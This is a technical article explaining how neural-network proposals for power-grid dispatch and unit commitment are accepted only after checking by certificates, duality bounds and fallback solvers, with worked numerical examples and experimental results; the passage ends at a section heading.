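# Learned proposals checked by certified solvers in safety-critical systems

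## How the design works and the grid problems it serves

Pairing a learned proposal with a separate check is a way to use machine learning in systems where a wrong answer is expensive or dangerous. A learned model makes a suggestion, such as a schedule for power stations, a starting point for a long calculation, or the next movement of an aircraft's control surfaces. A separate procedure, which does not depend on the model being right, decides whether to use the suggestion. If it rejects the suggestion, a conventional method takes over. The design is well developed in power-grid optimization. Related designs exist in aircraft control, where a monitor can switch to a backup controller, and in automated logic, where solvers for logical formulas (SAT solvers) write proofs that another program checks.

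Grid operators solve nearly the same problem again and again with slightly different demand, and a neural network can speed this up by imitating the solver in milliseconds. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) points to earlier work on networks whose schedules cost less than 1 percent more than necessary on average, but can cost over 100 percent more than necessary in the worst case. An operator cannot tell from the schedule alone whether it is close to the lowest cost or far too expensive.

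### One dispatch run

In an invented example, a control centre sets the output of three power stations every few minutes, and demand is 900 megawatts. Station A can produce up to 500 megawatts at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, station B up to 400 at 30 dollars, and station C up to 300 at 50 dollars. The cheapest schedule runs A and B at full output and leaves C at zero, which costs 22,000 dollars an hour. A real grid has thousands of lines that can each overload, so finding the cheapest schedule requires a solver.

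The *proposer* is the learned component, here an untrusted neural network. It suggests 500, 390 and 10 megawatts. The *checker*, the procedure that decides whether the control centre may use a proposal, adds the three outputs, gets 900, and compares each with its limit. Checking the cost is harder, because the control centre tolerates at most 2 percent above the least possible cost, which the checker does not have. The network therefore also supplies a *certificate*, data that let a checker confirm a claim about an answer without repeating the whole computation. Here the certificate is a set of prices, from which the checker uses linear programming duality to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any schedule. If this bound is 21,800 dollars, the proposed schedule, at 22,200 dollars, is 1.8 percent above it. The schedule is then at most 1.8 percent above the true minimum, so the control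 centre uses it.

Suppose the network had produced slightly worse prices, and the floor had been 21,600. The same schedule would lie 2.8 percent above this floor, and the checker would reject it. The control centre would then use its *fallback*, the trusted method for rejected proposals, which is usually the conventional solver it would have run anyway. Klamkin and colleagues built their dispatch solver on this pattern. It predicts a schedule and a bound, computes the gap between them, and returns the prediction if the gap is within the user's tolerance. Otherwise, it calls a classical solver.

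The rejected schedule did, however, meet the *specification*, the formal statement of what the checker tests, including the model of the system. Here the specification requires that the outputs add up to demand, that each station stays within its limits, and that the cost is within 2 percent of the minimum. The schedule's *optimality gap*, the difference between its cost and the least possible cost, is 200 dollars, or 0.9 percent. (The term can also mean a proven upper bound on that difference, which was 600 dollars in the rejected run.) A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proposal that violates the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects one that meets it. The control centre's checker is sound but incomplete.

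Incompleteness slows the system but doesn't weaken its guarantee. If proposing and checking take a tenth of a second, the solver takes ten seconds, and the checker rejects one proposal in five, then the average run takes 2.1 seconds. If the checker rejects everything, each run takes 10.1 seconds, slightly longer than with no network, and every schedule the control centre issues still comes from the solver it used before. An operator with a deadline has to allow 10.1 seconds for each run, even if runs rarely take that long.

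The proposer's *remaining influence* is what it can still change even though every accepted proposal passes the check. The accepted schedule moved 10 megawatts from B to C, which cost somebody 200 dollars an hour and benefited whoever owns C. Even with the best possible floor, 22,000 dollars, the proposer could give station C up to 22 megawatts in every interval and never fail the check.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the checker's code and the computer it runs on, the demand figures, the stations' limits and costs, and the fallback for the runs that use it. The network is outside the trusted base only if it cannot alter the data. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) warn that a program could tamper with its input, so the checker should keep a private copy or monitor changes. They also show how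 easily a specification can leave something out. A checker for a sorting program, for example, must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input.

### Three optimization problems

*Economic dispatch* is the problem of the example: choosing the output of generators already running so that demand is met at least cost. In the version that Klamkin and colleagues use, the variables are the output $p$ of each generator, the flow $f$ on each line, and an overflow $\xi$ by which a line exceeds its rating. With demand $d$, the problem is

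$$\min_{p,f,\xi}\; c^\top p + M\,e^\top \xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad e^\top p = e^\top d,\quad f = \Phi(A_g p - A_d d),$$
$$\underline{p}\le p\le\overline{p},\qquad \underline{f}-\xi\le f\le\overline{f}+\xi,\qquad \xi\ge 0.$$

The vector $e$ consists of ones, so the first constraint sets total output equal to total demand. The matrices $A_g$ and $A_d$ place generators and loads on the network, and $\Phi$ gives the share of each injected megawatt that ends up on each line. Every expression is linear, so this is a linear program, which solvers handle reliably even at very large sizes. A schedule that overloads a line still satisfies the constraints, but the overflow term adds a penalty to its cost, with $M$ set to 150,000. A checker that tests only the constraints would therefore accept the overload, and one that tests total cost to within a percentage could accept a small overload if the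 total cost is large enough.

*Unit commitment*, which comes earlier in the day, is the choice of which generators to switch on and when. Each generator has a yes-or-no variable for each hour, alongside its output. The output must be zero when the variable is "no" and between a minimum and a maximum when it is "yes". The minimum is often well above zero because a large steam plant cannot idle. Further constraints limit how fast output may change, how long a unit must stay on or off once it has switched, and how much spare capacity must be ready. The objective adds start-up costs to fuel costs. With linear costs, this is a mixed-integer linear program. A hundred generators over 24 hours give 2,400 yes-or-no variables, and the number of on-off patterns has 723 digits. Solvers use branch and bound, which splits the patterns into groups, computes a lower bound on the cost within each group, and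 discards groups whose bound is higher than the cost of the best schedule found so far. They normally stop when the cost of the best schedule is within a set tolerance of the overall lower bound, so an operator who runs unit commitment already accepts an optimality gap.

*AC optimal power flow* means choosing generator outputs and voltages at least cost under the nonlinear equations of alternating current. The voltage at each node of the grid (a "bus") has a magnitude and an angle, which engineers write together as one complex number. Dada and Lawrence (2025), in *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF*, state the central constraint as

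$$S_g - S_l = V \odot (YV)^*,$$

where $S_g$ is the power generated at each bus, $S_l$ the power consumed there, $V$ the voltages, and $Y$ a matrix describing the lines; $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the star is complex conjugation. Inequalities bound the voltage magnitudes, the real and reactive output of the generators, and the flow on each line. Because the equation multiplies voltages by voltages, the set of permitted operating points is nonconvex: a point halfway between two permitted ones may violate the equation. A solver can then stop at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves although a cheaper one exists elsewhere.

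The usual workaround is the linear "DC" approximation. It fixes every voltage magnitude at its nominal value, assumes small angle differences and ignores resistance, so the flow on a line depends only on the difference in angle between its ends. The matrix $\Phi$ in economic dispatch normally uses the same approximation. Even a flawless check of a dispatch schedule therefore doesn't cover voltages, because the specification doesn't include them. To test whether solutions of the linear problem are feasible, Dada and Lawrence keep some of the variables and recompute the others from the full equations.

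### Where a proposal enters

A learned model can give the solver a *warm start*, a starting point meant to help it finish sooner. The solver then checks its own answer with the same stopping test it would apply from any other starting point, so a bad start wastes iterations but doesn't weaken the check. The solver always has to run, which limits the time saved. Klamkin and colleagues report speedups of 2 to 25 times in earlier work of this kind. In a nonconvex problem, the starting point can also determine which local optimum the solver reaches, and the stopping test does not detect that.

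A model can instead simplify the problem before the solver runs. Suppose it predicts that a line will stay below its limit, and the solver works without that limit. The checker must then test the answer against every limit that the model dropped. If they all hold, the answer is also the cheapest for the full problem (as long as the solver found the true minimum), because removing limits can never raise the minimum cost. If the answer violates a dropped limit, the solver runs again with that limit restored. Dada and Lawrence describe a 2019 method by Robson and colleagues that expands the reduced problem in this way until it covers every limit that matters.

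Fixing decisions works differently because it only removes options. If the model fixes a generator as off all day, any schedule the solver finds is still valid for the full problem. But that choice may rule out the cheapest schedule, or every valid schedule. Checking the answer against the constraints can't reveal the extra cost, so the checker needs a lower bound on cost from the full problem.

The most ambitious use skips the solver and offers the model's output as the candidate answer. The checker then has to examine both the constraints and the cost, as in the dispatch run above. Many published models of this type come without such a check. DeepOPF-V, a neural network that Dada and Lawrence re-examine, predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates the generator outputs from those voltages. Its design guarantees that the voltages stay within bounds, but whether the other limits hold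 depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### Why a check can cost less than a solution

A computer can check a dispatch schedule against its constraints by multiplying a few matrices by the schedule once and comparing the results with the limits, while a solver repeats similar work many times to find the schedule. Even for AC optimal power flow, which is hard to solve, checking feasibility means substituting the voltages into the power flow equation and seeing whether the two sides agree.

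Checking that a proposed schedule is feasible requires examining only that schedule, but proving it optimal requires showing that no other feasible schedule is better. Graph theory has a similar asymmetry. Two networks of nodes and edges are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. In *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*, Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023) explain that anyone can verify a proposed relabelling, but a program's bare statement that no relabelling exists gives the reader nothing to verify. They extended an isomorphism algorithm so that it writes out a proof, which a much simpler independent program checks.

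A good certificate reduces a claim about every possible solution to a small calculation. In maximum matching, for example, the task is to pick as many edges of a graph as possible so that no two share a node. The certificate that McConnell and colleagues describe labels each node with a whole number so that every edge either touches a node labelled 1 or joins two nodes with the same label of 2 or more. A matching can use at most one edge for each node labelled 1, and among the nodes that share a higher label it can use at most half as many edges as there are nodes. The sum of these limits is an upper bound on the size of any matching, so if the program's matching reaches it, that matching is optimal. The proof that such a labelling always exists is hard, but the user does not need it.

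Certificates can be larger for mixed-integer problems such as unit commitment, because a full certificate of optimality has to account for every group of patterns the solver discarded. No known type of certificate stays short for all such problems, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

### From program checking to verified checkers

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started a theory of program checking, which tests each output instead of proving the program correct. The checker is a randomized procedure that may call the program on other inputs. It must reject a wrong output with high probability and accept when the program is correct on every input. If the output is correct but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. McConnell and colleagues instead require a *certifying algorithm*, which produces a certificate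 with each output, and a checker simple enough for a user to see why its acceptance proves the answer correct.

Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, turned to this approach after an embarrassing bug in LEDA, their library of graph and geometry algorithms. In 1991 they added a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. The underlying algorithm was known to be correct, and they had tried the program on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They took some days to find the bug. They then changed the test to output evidence for each answer, with an embedding if the graph is planar and a forbidden subgraph if it is not. Over the following years they added certificates and checkers to many other LEDA programs.

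Checkers were long assumed to be correct because they were short. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) replaced this assumption with machine-checked proofs for three graph problems. The proofs show that each checker accepts a certificate exactly when it is valid, and that a valid certificate implies a correct answer. In the LEDA book, the matching algorithm and its correctness proof fill about 15 pages, and the checker fills one. Although the library's designers cared greatly about correctness, this short checker was unsound because it never confirmed that the edges of the proposed matching belonged to the graph.

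Some of the system still has to be trusted without proof. Alkassar and colleagues verified checkers written in C but left LEDA's own C++ code unverified. They relied on two verification tools and translated statements between them by hand. Their theorems also assume well-formed input. If the input is malformed, the checker may do anything, including run forever.

### Trusted and certifying solvers

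"Certified" has two meanings in this field. It can mean that the answer came from a *trusted solver*, one whose answers people accept because of its design and record, or that a *certifying solver* delivered a certificate with the answer and an independent checker confirmed it. The first kind of assurance is about the solver in general, so a bug can still make a particular answer wrong. McConnell and colleagues give an example from version 4.2 of the mathematics package Mathematica. Asked to minimize x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2. Substituting 2 into the constraints would have exposed the mistake.

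Commercial linear-programming solvers are far better than that, but the same survey notes that their floating-point arithmetic introduces rounding errors, and it cites problems on which popular solvers failed. For linear programs, this can be remedied because the solver also returns a basis, in effect a list of which limits are tight at the optimum. A second program can use that list to recompute the solution in exact fractions, which is slower than floating-point arithmetic, and confirm the solver's answer.

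A hybrid grid solver can use both kinds of assurance. The algorithm of Klamkin and colleagues releases the neural network's schedule only if the schedule and its bound pass the gap test. If they fail, the algorithm releases the classical solver's answer without testing it. That solver also returns a schedule and a bound, so an operator could run the same test on its answer in very little extra time.

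## Economic dispatch: accepting a predicted schedule on a proven cost bound

In the three-station example, a set of prices was the certificate for a schedule's cost. Klamkin and colleagues train two neural networks, one to predict the schedule and one to predict the prices. A smaller example shows why prices give a bound.

### A lower bound from a price

For example, suppose a grid without line limits has to meet a demand of 150 megawatts with two generators that can each produce up to 100 megawatts. G1 costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour and G2 costs 30. The cheapest schedule runs G1 at 100 megawatts and G2 at 50, for 3,500 dollars an hour.

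Now choose any price $\lambda$. In a schedule that meets the demand $D$, the outputs $p_i$ add up to $D$, so the total cost satisfies

$$\sum_i c_i p_i \;=\; \lambda D + \sum_i (c_i-\lambda)\,p_i \;\ge\; \lambda D - \sum_i \overline{p}_i \max(0,\lambda-c_i).$$

The inequality replaces each generator's term with the smallest value that term can take. The term is smallest at full output $\overline{p}_i$ if the generator is cheaper than $\lambda$, and at zero output if it is more expensive. The right-hand side does not depend on the schedule, so it is a lower bound on the cost of every feasible schedule. This is *weak duality*, and the prices, together with the values that follow from them, form a *dual solution*. In a linear program, the best prices make the bound equal to the minimum cost, so a good enough pair of predictions can always pass the check.

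Suppose the first network proposes 98 and 52 megawatts, which costs 3,520 dollars, and the second predicts a price of 29.90 dollars. The bound is 150 × 29.90 − 100 × 9.90 = 3,495 dollars. The gap of 25 dollars is 0.72 percent of the bound, so a checker with a 1 percent tolerance accepts the schedule. The schedule costs 20 dollars, or 0.57 percent, more than the minimum, and the other 5 dollars come from the slightly wrong price. Dividing by the bound instead of the unknown minimum can only make the check stricter, because the bound never exceeds the minimum.

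With a predicted price of 25 dollars, the bound is 3,750 − 500 = 3,250 dollars. The gap is then 8.3 percent, so the checker rejects the same schedule. The schedule passes only if the predicted price is within about 30 cents of 30 dollars.

The gap can also be read as forgone profit. At a price of 29.90 dollars, G1's owner would earn the most at full output, so running at 98 megawatts forgoes 2 × 9.90 = 19.80 dollars. G2 loses 10 cents on each of its 52 megawatt-hours, or 5.20 dollars, which its owner could avoid by producing nothing. Together these amounts equal the gap of 25 dollars. A tolerance on the gap therefore caps the total profit that generators forgo at the predicted prices, though a single owner may bear all of it.

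### Making both predictions feasible

Comparing a schedule's cost with the bound is valid only if the schedule is feasible. A schedule of 98 and 51 megawatts falls one megawatt short of demand and costs 3,490 dollars, 5 dollars below the bound. A test that checks only whether the gap is under 1 percent would accept it. Klamkin and colleagues' algorithm has no separate feasibility test. It relies on repair layers, which are fixed calculations that turn each network's output into a feasible answer.

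The layer for schedules comes from Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*. The network first predicts an output within each generator's limits. If the total is too low, the layer raises every generator's output by the same fraction of its remaining headroom. Suppose the raw prediction in the example was 97.5 and 40 megawatts, 12.5 short of demand. The generators have 2.5 and 60 megawatts of headroom, or 62.5 in total. Each therefore rises by a fifth of its headroom, and the schedule becomes 98 and 52 megawatts. If the total is too high, every generator's output falls by the same fraction of the distance to its minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that the result meets demand and respects every generator's limits as long as demand lies between zero and total capacity. If demand exceeds capacity, the layer runs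 every generator at full output and some demand remains unmet.

Multiplying the outputs by a matrix gives the line flows, and the flows determine the overflows, so the remaining constraints hold by construction. A schedule can meet every constraint and still be expensive. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary network without the layer and repaired its schedules afterwards, the repaired schedules cost 3 to 21 percent too much on average, depending on the grid. Training with the layer inside the network reduced the average excess to between 0.2 and 1.3 percent.

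On a grid with line limits, one price is not enough. The second network predicts $\lambda$ and also a vector $\pi$ with one entry per line, which reflects how much the line's limit adds to the cost. In the notation of the dispatch problem above, with $z = c-\lambda e-(\Phi A_g)^\top\pi$, the bound is

$$\begin{aligned}L(\lambda,\pi)=\;&\lambda\, e^\top d+(\Phi A_d d)^\top\pi+\underline{f}^\top\max(0,\pi)-\overline{f}^\top\max(0,-\pi)\\&+\underline{p}^\top\max(0,z)-\overline{p}^\top\max(0,-z).\end{aligned}$$

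As in the small example, each term with a maximum uses, for one generator or one line, the value within its limits that makes the total cheapest. The entries of $\pi$ must stay between $-M$ and $M$, because outside that range relief on a line would be worth more than the penalty for overloading it, and no finite bound would exist. For the largest grid in the experiments, the network predicts 16,050 numbers in this way.

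*Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) proves that this completion step works if every variable has finite limits. A short formula then extends any admissible prediction to a full dual solution, which gives the highest bound available for the predicted values. A poor prediction can lower the bound but never push it above the true minimum, so the check is sound without any trust in the network's weights.

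The acceptance rule does require trust in the code around the learned models. Klamkin and colleagues compile the prediction, the repair and the cost calculation into one program that runs on the graphics processor (GPU). A bug in a repair layer could produce an infeasible schedule with a small or even negative gap between its cost and the bound, and the rule would accept it. A second program, written separately, could recompute feasibility, cost and bound from the released numbers. The repair code would then no longer need to be trusted, but the process would be somewhat slower.

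Because both predictions are always feasible, the gap can serve as the training objective, and no dispatch problems have to be solved beforehand. In each of 5,000 rounds, Klamkin and colleagues draw 20,480 new demand patterns and adjust the two networks' weights to reduce the average gap. In a second version, they penalize only the part of the gap above 1 percent, since anything below that already passes the check.

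### Speed on three European grids

The experiments use three models of the European transmission system, with 1,354, 2,869 and 9,241 buses. For each grid, the researchers drew 240,000 demand patterns, the number needed to study 10,000 scenarios of one day in hourly steps. They measured how much faster the hybrid solver finished the batch than a classical solver alone.

| Grid | Training penalizes | Speedup at 0.5% tolerance | At 1% | At 2% |
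|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | the whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 buses | only the gap above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | the whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 buses | only the gap above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | the whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 buses | only the gap above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

These are averages over networks with different random starting weights, and some vary a lot. The 589, for example, has a spread of 200 either way. The 1.9 in the second row is the result when an operator sets a tighter tolerance than the one used in training. More than half of the solver's work remains in that case, because training did not reward the networks for reducing the gap further once it was under 1 percent.

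The published times also allow an estimate of how often the checker rejects a prediction. On the largest grid, predicting the whole batch takes 0.64 seconds and solving it with the classical solver takes 711 seconds, so the speedup could not exceed about 1,110 even with no rejections. The speedup of 925 at 1 percent leaves about 0.13 seconds for the fallback solver, enough for about 40 average cases out of 240,000. At 0.5 percent, the networks trained on the whole gap leave about 8 seconds of solver time, enough for roughly one case in 90.

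The speedup is measured against HiGHS, an open-source solver running the simplex method on ordinary processors. Klamkin and colleagues give HiGHS a strong formulation that adds a line limit only when a solution violates it. This makes HiGHS 15 times faster than with a standard formulation on the smallest grid and 250 times faster on the largest. They solved the cases individually and calculated how long 24 processors would take with perfectly divided work, rather than running the batch on 24 processors. They also left out the time for building each problem, while the networks' time includes moving data to and from the GPU, an Nvidia H200. All of these choices favour the classical solver. But they ran no classical method on the GPU, so some of the networks' speed advantage may come from the hardware.

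The gain matters for large batches of dispatch problems but hardly at all for a single run. The 711 seconds on 24 processors amount to 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, which is already fast enough for an operator who dispatches every five minutes. But Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck estimate that assessing a grid's risk in real time would require solving hundreds of thousands of dispatch problems within seconds.

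Training also takes time. It took 70 minutes for the largest grid, while the classical solver needed 12 minutes for the entire batch, so the networks save computing time only from about the sixth batch onward. They may not stay useful that long on real grids, where, as Chen and colleagues point out, the set of running generators and the grid's layout typically change every hour. In these experiments only demand varies, while the lines, the costs and the set of running generators stay fixed. An operator can train in advance for the conditions forecast for the next day, but a sudden outage changes the problem the networks were trained to solve.

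The test cases also resemble the training cases closely, because both come from the same sampling method. *PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025), a collection of data sets for such problems, describes it. A random factor scales all loads together, between 70 and 110 percent of a reference level on the 1,354-bus grid and between 60 and 100 percent on the other two. Each load then varies on its own by up to 20 percent. The measured speedups therefore apply to days that fit this pattern. The cost bound holds for any demand, by weak duality. On an unusual day the operator still has the guarantee but loses time, and rejections may cluster in the stressed hours when time is short.

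The guarantee applies to a simplified linear model of the grid, which leaves out voltages and reactive power. This version also has no reserve requirement, no limit on how fast generators can change their output and no precaution against the failure of a line. Most electricity markets in the United States rely on the linear approximation, and a conventional solver would work with it too, so it is less of a concession than the missing reserves. Adding reserves looks feasible, since Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck had already built a repair layer for them in 2023.

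Allowing overloads at a penalty also follows practice in American markets. Chen and colleagues set the penalty at 1,500 dollars per megawatt, based on the values used by MISO, the operator of a large Midwestern market. The figure of 150,000 in the newer work is probably the same price per 100 megawatts, a common unit in such models. On a grid that costs 3 million dollars an hour to run, a 1 percent tolerance is 30,000 dollars, enough to cover the penalty on 20 megawatts of overload that the cheapest schedule would have avoided. An operator who finds this unacceptable needs a separate test on the overloads.

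### Average accuracy and the worst case

Before anyone checked each schedule separately, the argument for dispatch networks was their average accuracy. In experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2023, the best networks had average gaps between 0.2 and 0.8 percent on five of six grids. The average gap was 1.3 percent on the sixth, a model of the French grid with more congested lines.

Those averages are geometric means, taken after adding one percentage point to each gap and then subtracting it from the result, so they give little weight to rare large errors. If 99 schedules cost 0.3 percent more than the minimum and one costs twice the minimum, the ordinary average gap is 1.3 percent, but the geometric version is 0.36 percent.

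Researchers therefore tried to calculate a trained network's worst-case errors before using it. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) translated trained networks into mixed-integer programs and searched for the inputs with the largest errors. Average performance was satisfactory, but the worst violations of the grid's constraints were substantial.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, applied this idea to the cost of dispatch schedules from networks with a repair layer. Their program looks for a demand pattern $x$ and a feasible schedule $y$ that maximize

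$$c\big(x,\,f(x)\big)-c(x,y),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's schedule and $c$ the cost. Earlier work had required $y$ to be the cheapest schedule for $x$, which adds many variables and constraints. Chen, Zhao and colleagues observed that this requirement is superfluous, because maximizing the difference already drives $y$ to the cheapest schedule. The network enters the program through its individual units. Each unit passes on its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it takes one yes-or-no variable to describe.

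On a 300-bus grid with every load within 5 percent of its reference value, the largest excess cost was 546,000 dollars. When total demand could also vary by 5 percent, it was 651,000 dollars, and the solver took almost three hours to prove it. For variations of 10 and 20 percent, the solver reached its six-hour limit having found only cases below 600,000 dollars. The true worst case must be at least as high as for 5 percent, because the wider range includes the narrower one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report excess costs only in dollars, and the figure of over 100 percent comes from Klamkin and colleagues' summary of their work.

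Proof is even harder on the 1,354-bus grid, the smallest of the three in the newer experiments. With total demand varying by up to 20 percent, a gradient-guided search helped the solver find a schedule that cost $579,000 too much. After six hours, the best proven upper bound on any schedule's excess cost was $236 million, which is too high to be of use to an operator.

Checking each schedule makes this ceiling unnecessary. Some demand patterns still produce disastrous schedules, but when one occurs, the gap is large and the classical solver takes over. The combined system's worst-case gap is therefore the tolerance, however badly the network performs. The operator also doesn't have to repeat a long verification after each retraining, or restrict the network to types of units that a mixed-integer program can describe.

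Verifying a network in advance can guarantee both the quality of its answers and the running time, while checking each case guarantees only the quality. If a network provably stayed within 1 percent over a whole range of demand, the operator could drop the fallback for that range and promise an answer in milliseconds. Work on such proofs continues. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that including worst-case violations in training reduced them by one to two orders of magnitude on grids of up to 793 buses, though it did not eliminate them.

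### Choosing a schedule within the tolerance

In the three-station example, a tolerance of 2 percent let the proposer shift 22 megawatts to the most expensive station. On a large grid, even 1 percent allows a much larger shift. The 9,241-bus grid has a reference demand of 312,000 megawatts. At an assumed average cost of 30 dollars per megawatt-hour, the hourly bill is about 9.4 million dollars, and 1 percent of it is 94,000 dollars. Moving one megawatt from a station that costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour to one that costs 30 adds 10 dollars an hour, so the proposer could move more than 9,000 megawatts, the output of several large power stations, if the lines had room for it. Unit commitments with nearly equal total costs raise a similar problem with payments, because they determine which stations run at all.

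Even without bad intent, a network may overuse one station because its training left a small bias there, and the bias would recur in every run. The excess cost does not average out, because no schedule can cost less than the minimum. On a system that spends 10 billion dollars a year on generation, an average excess of half a percent comes to 50 million dollars a year. An operator can limit this by tightening the tolerance, which sends more cases to the solver, or by recording over many runs which stations gain from the accepted deviations.

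### Prices that the certificate does not fix

Electricity markets also base the prices that generators receive on dual values. If an operator used the predicted dual values as prices, the proposer would influence what generators are paid, even when the gap is zero.

If demand in the example falls to 100 megawatts, G1 alone can serve it for 2,000 dollars. For any price from 20 to 30 dollars, the bound is $100\lambda-100(\lambda-20)=2{,}000$, so every price in that range proves the schedule exactly optimal. At 20 dollars, consumers pay 2,000 dollars an hour and G1 earns no profit. At 30 dollars, they pay 3,000, and the extra 1,000 goes to G1's owner. All these prices give the same loss, so training on the gap does not favor any of them. The price the network learns depends on its starting weights and on the other demand levels in its training data.

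Even where the correct price is unique, a tolerance allows a range of prices to pass. At 150 megawatts, only a price of 30 dollars closes the gap, but with the optimal schedule a 1 percent rule accepts any price from 29.31 to 30.69 dollars. The consumers' bill differs by about 208 dollars an hour between the two ends of that range.

This pricing ambiguity also occurs without learned models. In *Multiple Market-Clearing Prices, Electricity Market Design and Price Manipulation*, Hogan (2012) traces it to degenerate conditions that can arise under ordinary economic dispatch. He also proposes a test for transactions whose only purpose is to move prices to benefit other financial contracts. In *A Stochastic Electricity Market Clearing Formulation with Consistent Pricing Properties* (2015), two versions of the simplex method in the same commercial solver returned identical schedules but different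 prices for a small test system.

Markets deal with this by adding a rule. *Strict linear prices in non-convex European day-ahead electricity markets* (2012) explains that flows and prices may remain ambiguous after the auctioneer has selected the bids, and that two clearing programs, SESAM and COSMOS, resolved this with slightly different rules. In newer designs that plan for uncertain demand, several worst-case scenarios can also support different prices for the same dispatch at the same cost, according to *Locational Marginal Pricing for Adaptive Robust Look-Ahead Dispatch with Casual Affine Recourse* (2026). The operator then needs a selection rule from outside the optimization, and that rule affects what generators earn for being able to change their output quickly.

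A hybrid solver needs such a rule in its specification if its prices are to settle real payments. The rule might be to publish the lowest price that supports the optimal schedule. A trusted solver would compute that price, and the network's values would serve only as the certificate. The operator would then have to run the trusted solver for every interval that involves payments. Each case takes 0.07 seconds of processor time, so a market that clears every five minutes would have time to do this.

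## Unit commitment: learned hints and learned simplifications

Unit commitment has yes-or-no variables, so even the best prices may leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum cost. Operators therefore rely on branch and bound, and many learned methods are designed to speed up the solver rather than replace it. Some leave the problem unchanged. Others simplify it first, so the solver's proof applies to the simplified problem and may not hold for the original.

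### When the solver stops

Branch and bound gets its lower bound on cost by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. Every schedule allowed in the original problem is also allowed in the linear program, so the linear program's minimum cost cannot be higher than the true minimum.

Suppose demand is 150 megawatts for one hour. Generator C supplies 50 megawatts at $5 per megawatt-hour, and either A or B supplies the other 100. A costs $1,000 to start and $10 per megawatt-hour, while B costs nothing to start and $20.10 per megawatt-hour. Each can produce up to 120 megawatts. The schedule with A costs $2,250, and the one with B costs $2,260, or 0.44 percent more. If A could be five-sixths on for five-sixths of its start-up cost, the total would be only $2,083, which is a lower bound on the cost of any real schedule. A solver that has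 found the B schedule and this bound has proven a gap of 7.8 percent. It then splits the problem into a case with A off, where the minimum is $2,260, and a case with A on, where it is $2,250. This raises the lower bound to $2,250 and proves that the A schedule is the cheapest.

A large system needs far more splits, and operators rarely wait for the solver to finish them all. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, describes the usual rule, which is to stop when the best schedule costs at most $1+\alpha$ times the lower bound, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance, or when the solver reaches a time limit. If time runs out first, the operator gets the best schedule found so far, with a proven gap larger than $\alpha$. According to *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, by Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), MISO, the Midwestern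 market operator, has three or four hours to produce a schedule and must solve the problem several times in that window. The paper gives a solution time of about 20 minutes for one large case with a tolerance of 0.1 percent.

The operator has to trust that the solver's code computes the lower bound correctly, because branch and bound normally doesn't produce a certificate that a second program could check.

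Xavier and colleagues tested three learned shortcuts on nine models of European grids, with 1,888 to 6,515 buses and 297 to 1,388 generators. They filled gaps in the generator data with artificial values derived from public data from MISO and PJM, another American operator. For each grid, they solved 300 variations of a day for training and generated 50 more for testing. Generator costs varied by up to 5 percent, each bus's share of demand by up to 10 percent before rescaling, and peak demand by up to 7.5 percent. The generators and lines stayed the same, as they would for an operator who trains the model the day before and knows which equipment will be available.

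### Dropping line limits and checking them afterwards

A schedule must keep every line within its limit, even if any one line fails. The number of limits therefore grows with the square of the number of lines, and a large grid can have hundreds of millions of them. Very few affect the answer, and in these tests the solver needed about 11 for each hour of the schedule.

The conventional method that Xavier and colleagues used for comparison starts with no line limits. It solves the problem, checks the schedule against every limit, adds at most 15 violated limits for each hour, and repeats until the schedule violates none. MISO had independently tested this method and found it better than its own method. The conventional method took almost five rounds and 227 seconds on average.

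The learned version starts with the limits that are likely to matter. Its best variant includes every limit that was needed on at least 10 percent of the 300 training days. This reduced the average to 1.02 rounds and 80 seconds. A hypothetical predictor given the required limits in advance took 81 seconds, so a more sophisticated model could hardly have done better. The threshold is low because a missing limit can force a whole extra round, while an unnecessary one only slows the solver a little. Including every limit that had ever mattered in training added about 14 unnecessary ones per hour and raised the time to 91 seconds.

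Dropping limits *relaxes* the problem: it adds schedules to the set of permitted ones and removes none. If the final schedule passes a check of all the dropped limits, then

$$L_{\text{relaxed}}\;\le\; z_{\text{relaxed}}\;\le\; z_{\text{full}}\;\le\; z_{\text{schedule}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{relaxed}}$ is the lower bound that the solver proved, $z_{\text{relaxed}}$ is the minimum cost with the limits dropped, $z_{\text{full}}$ is the minimum cost with all limits in place, and $z_{\text{schedule}}$ is the cost of the schedule. The guarantee therefore also covers schedules that are optimal only to within a tolerance. If $L_{\text{relaxed}}$ and $z_{\text{schedule}}$ are within 0.1 percent of each other, the schedule's cost is within 0.1 percent of the true minimum. The last inequality depends on the schedule being feasible, so the check has to cover every dropped limit, including those for line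 failures. A bad prediction leads to extra rounds, but the check still detects any overload.

### Hints that leave the problem unchanged

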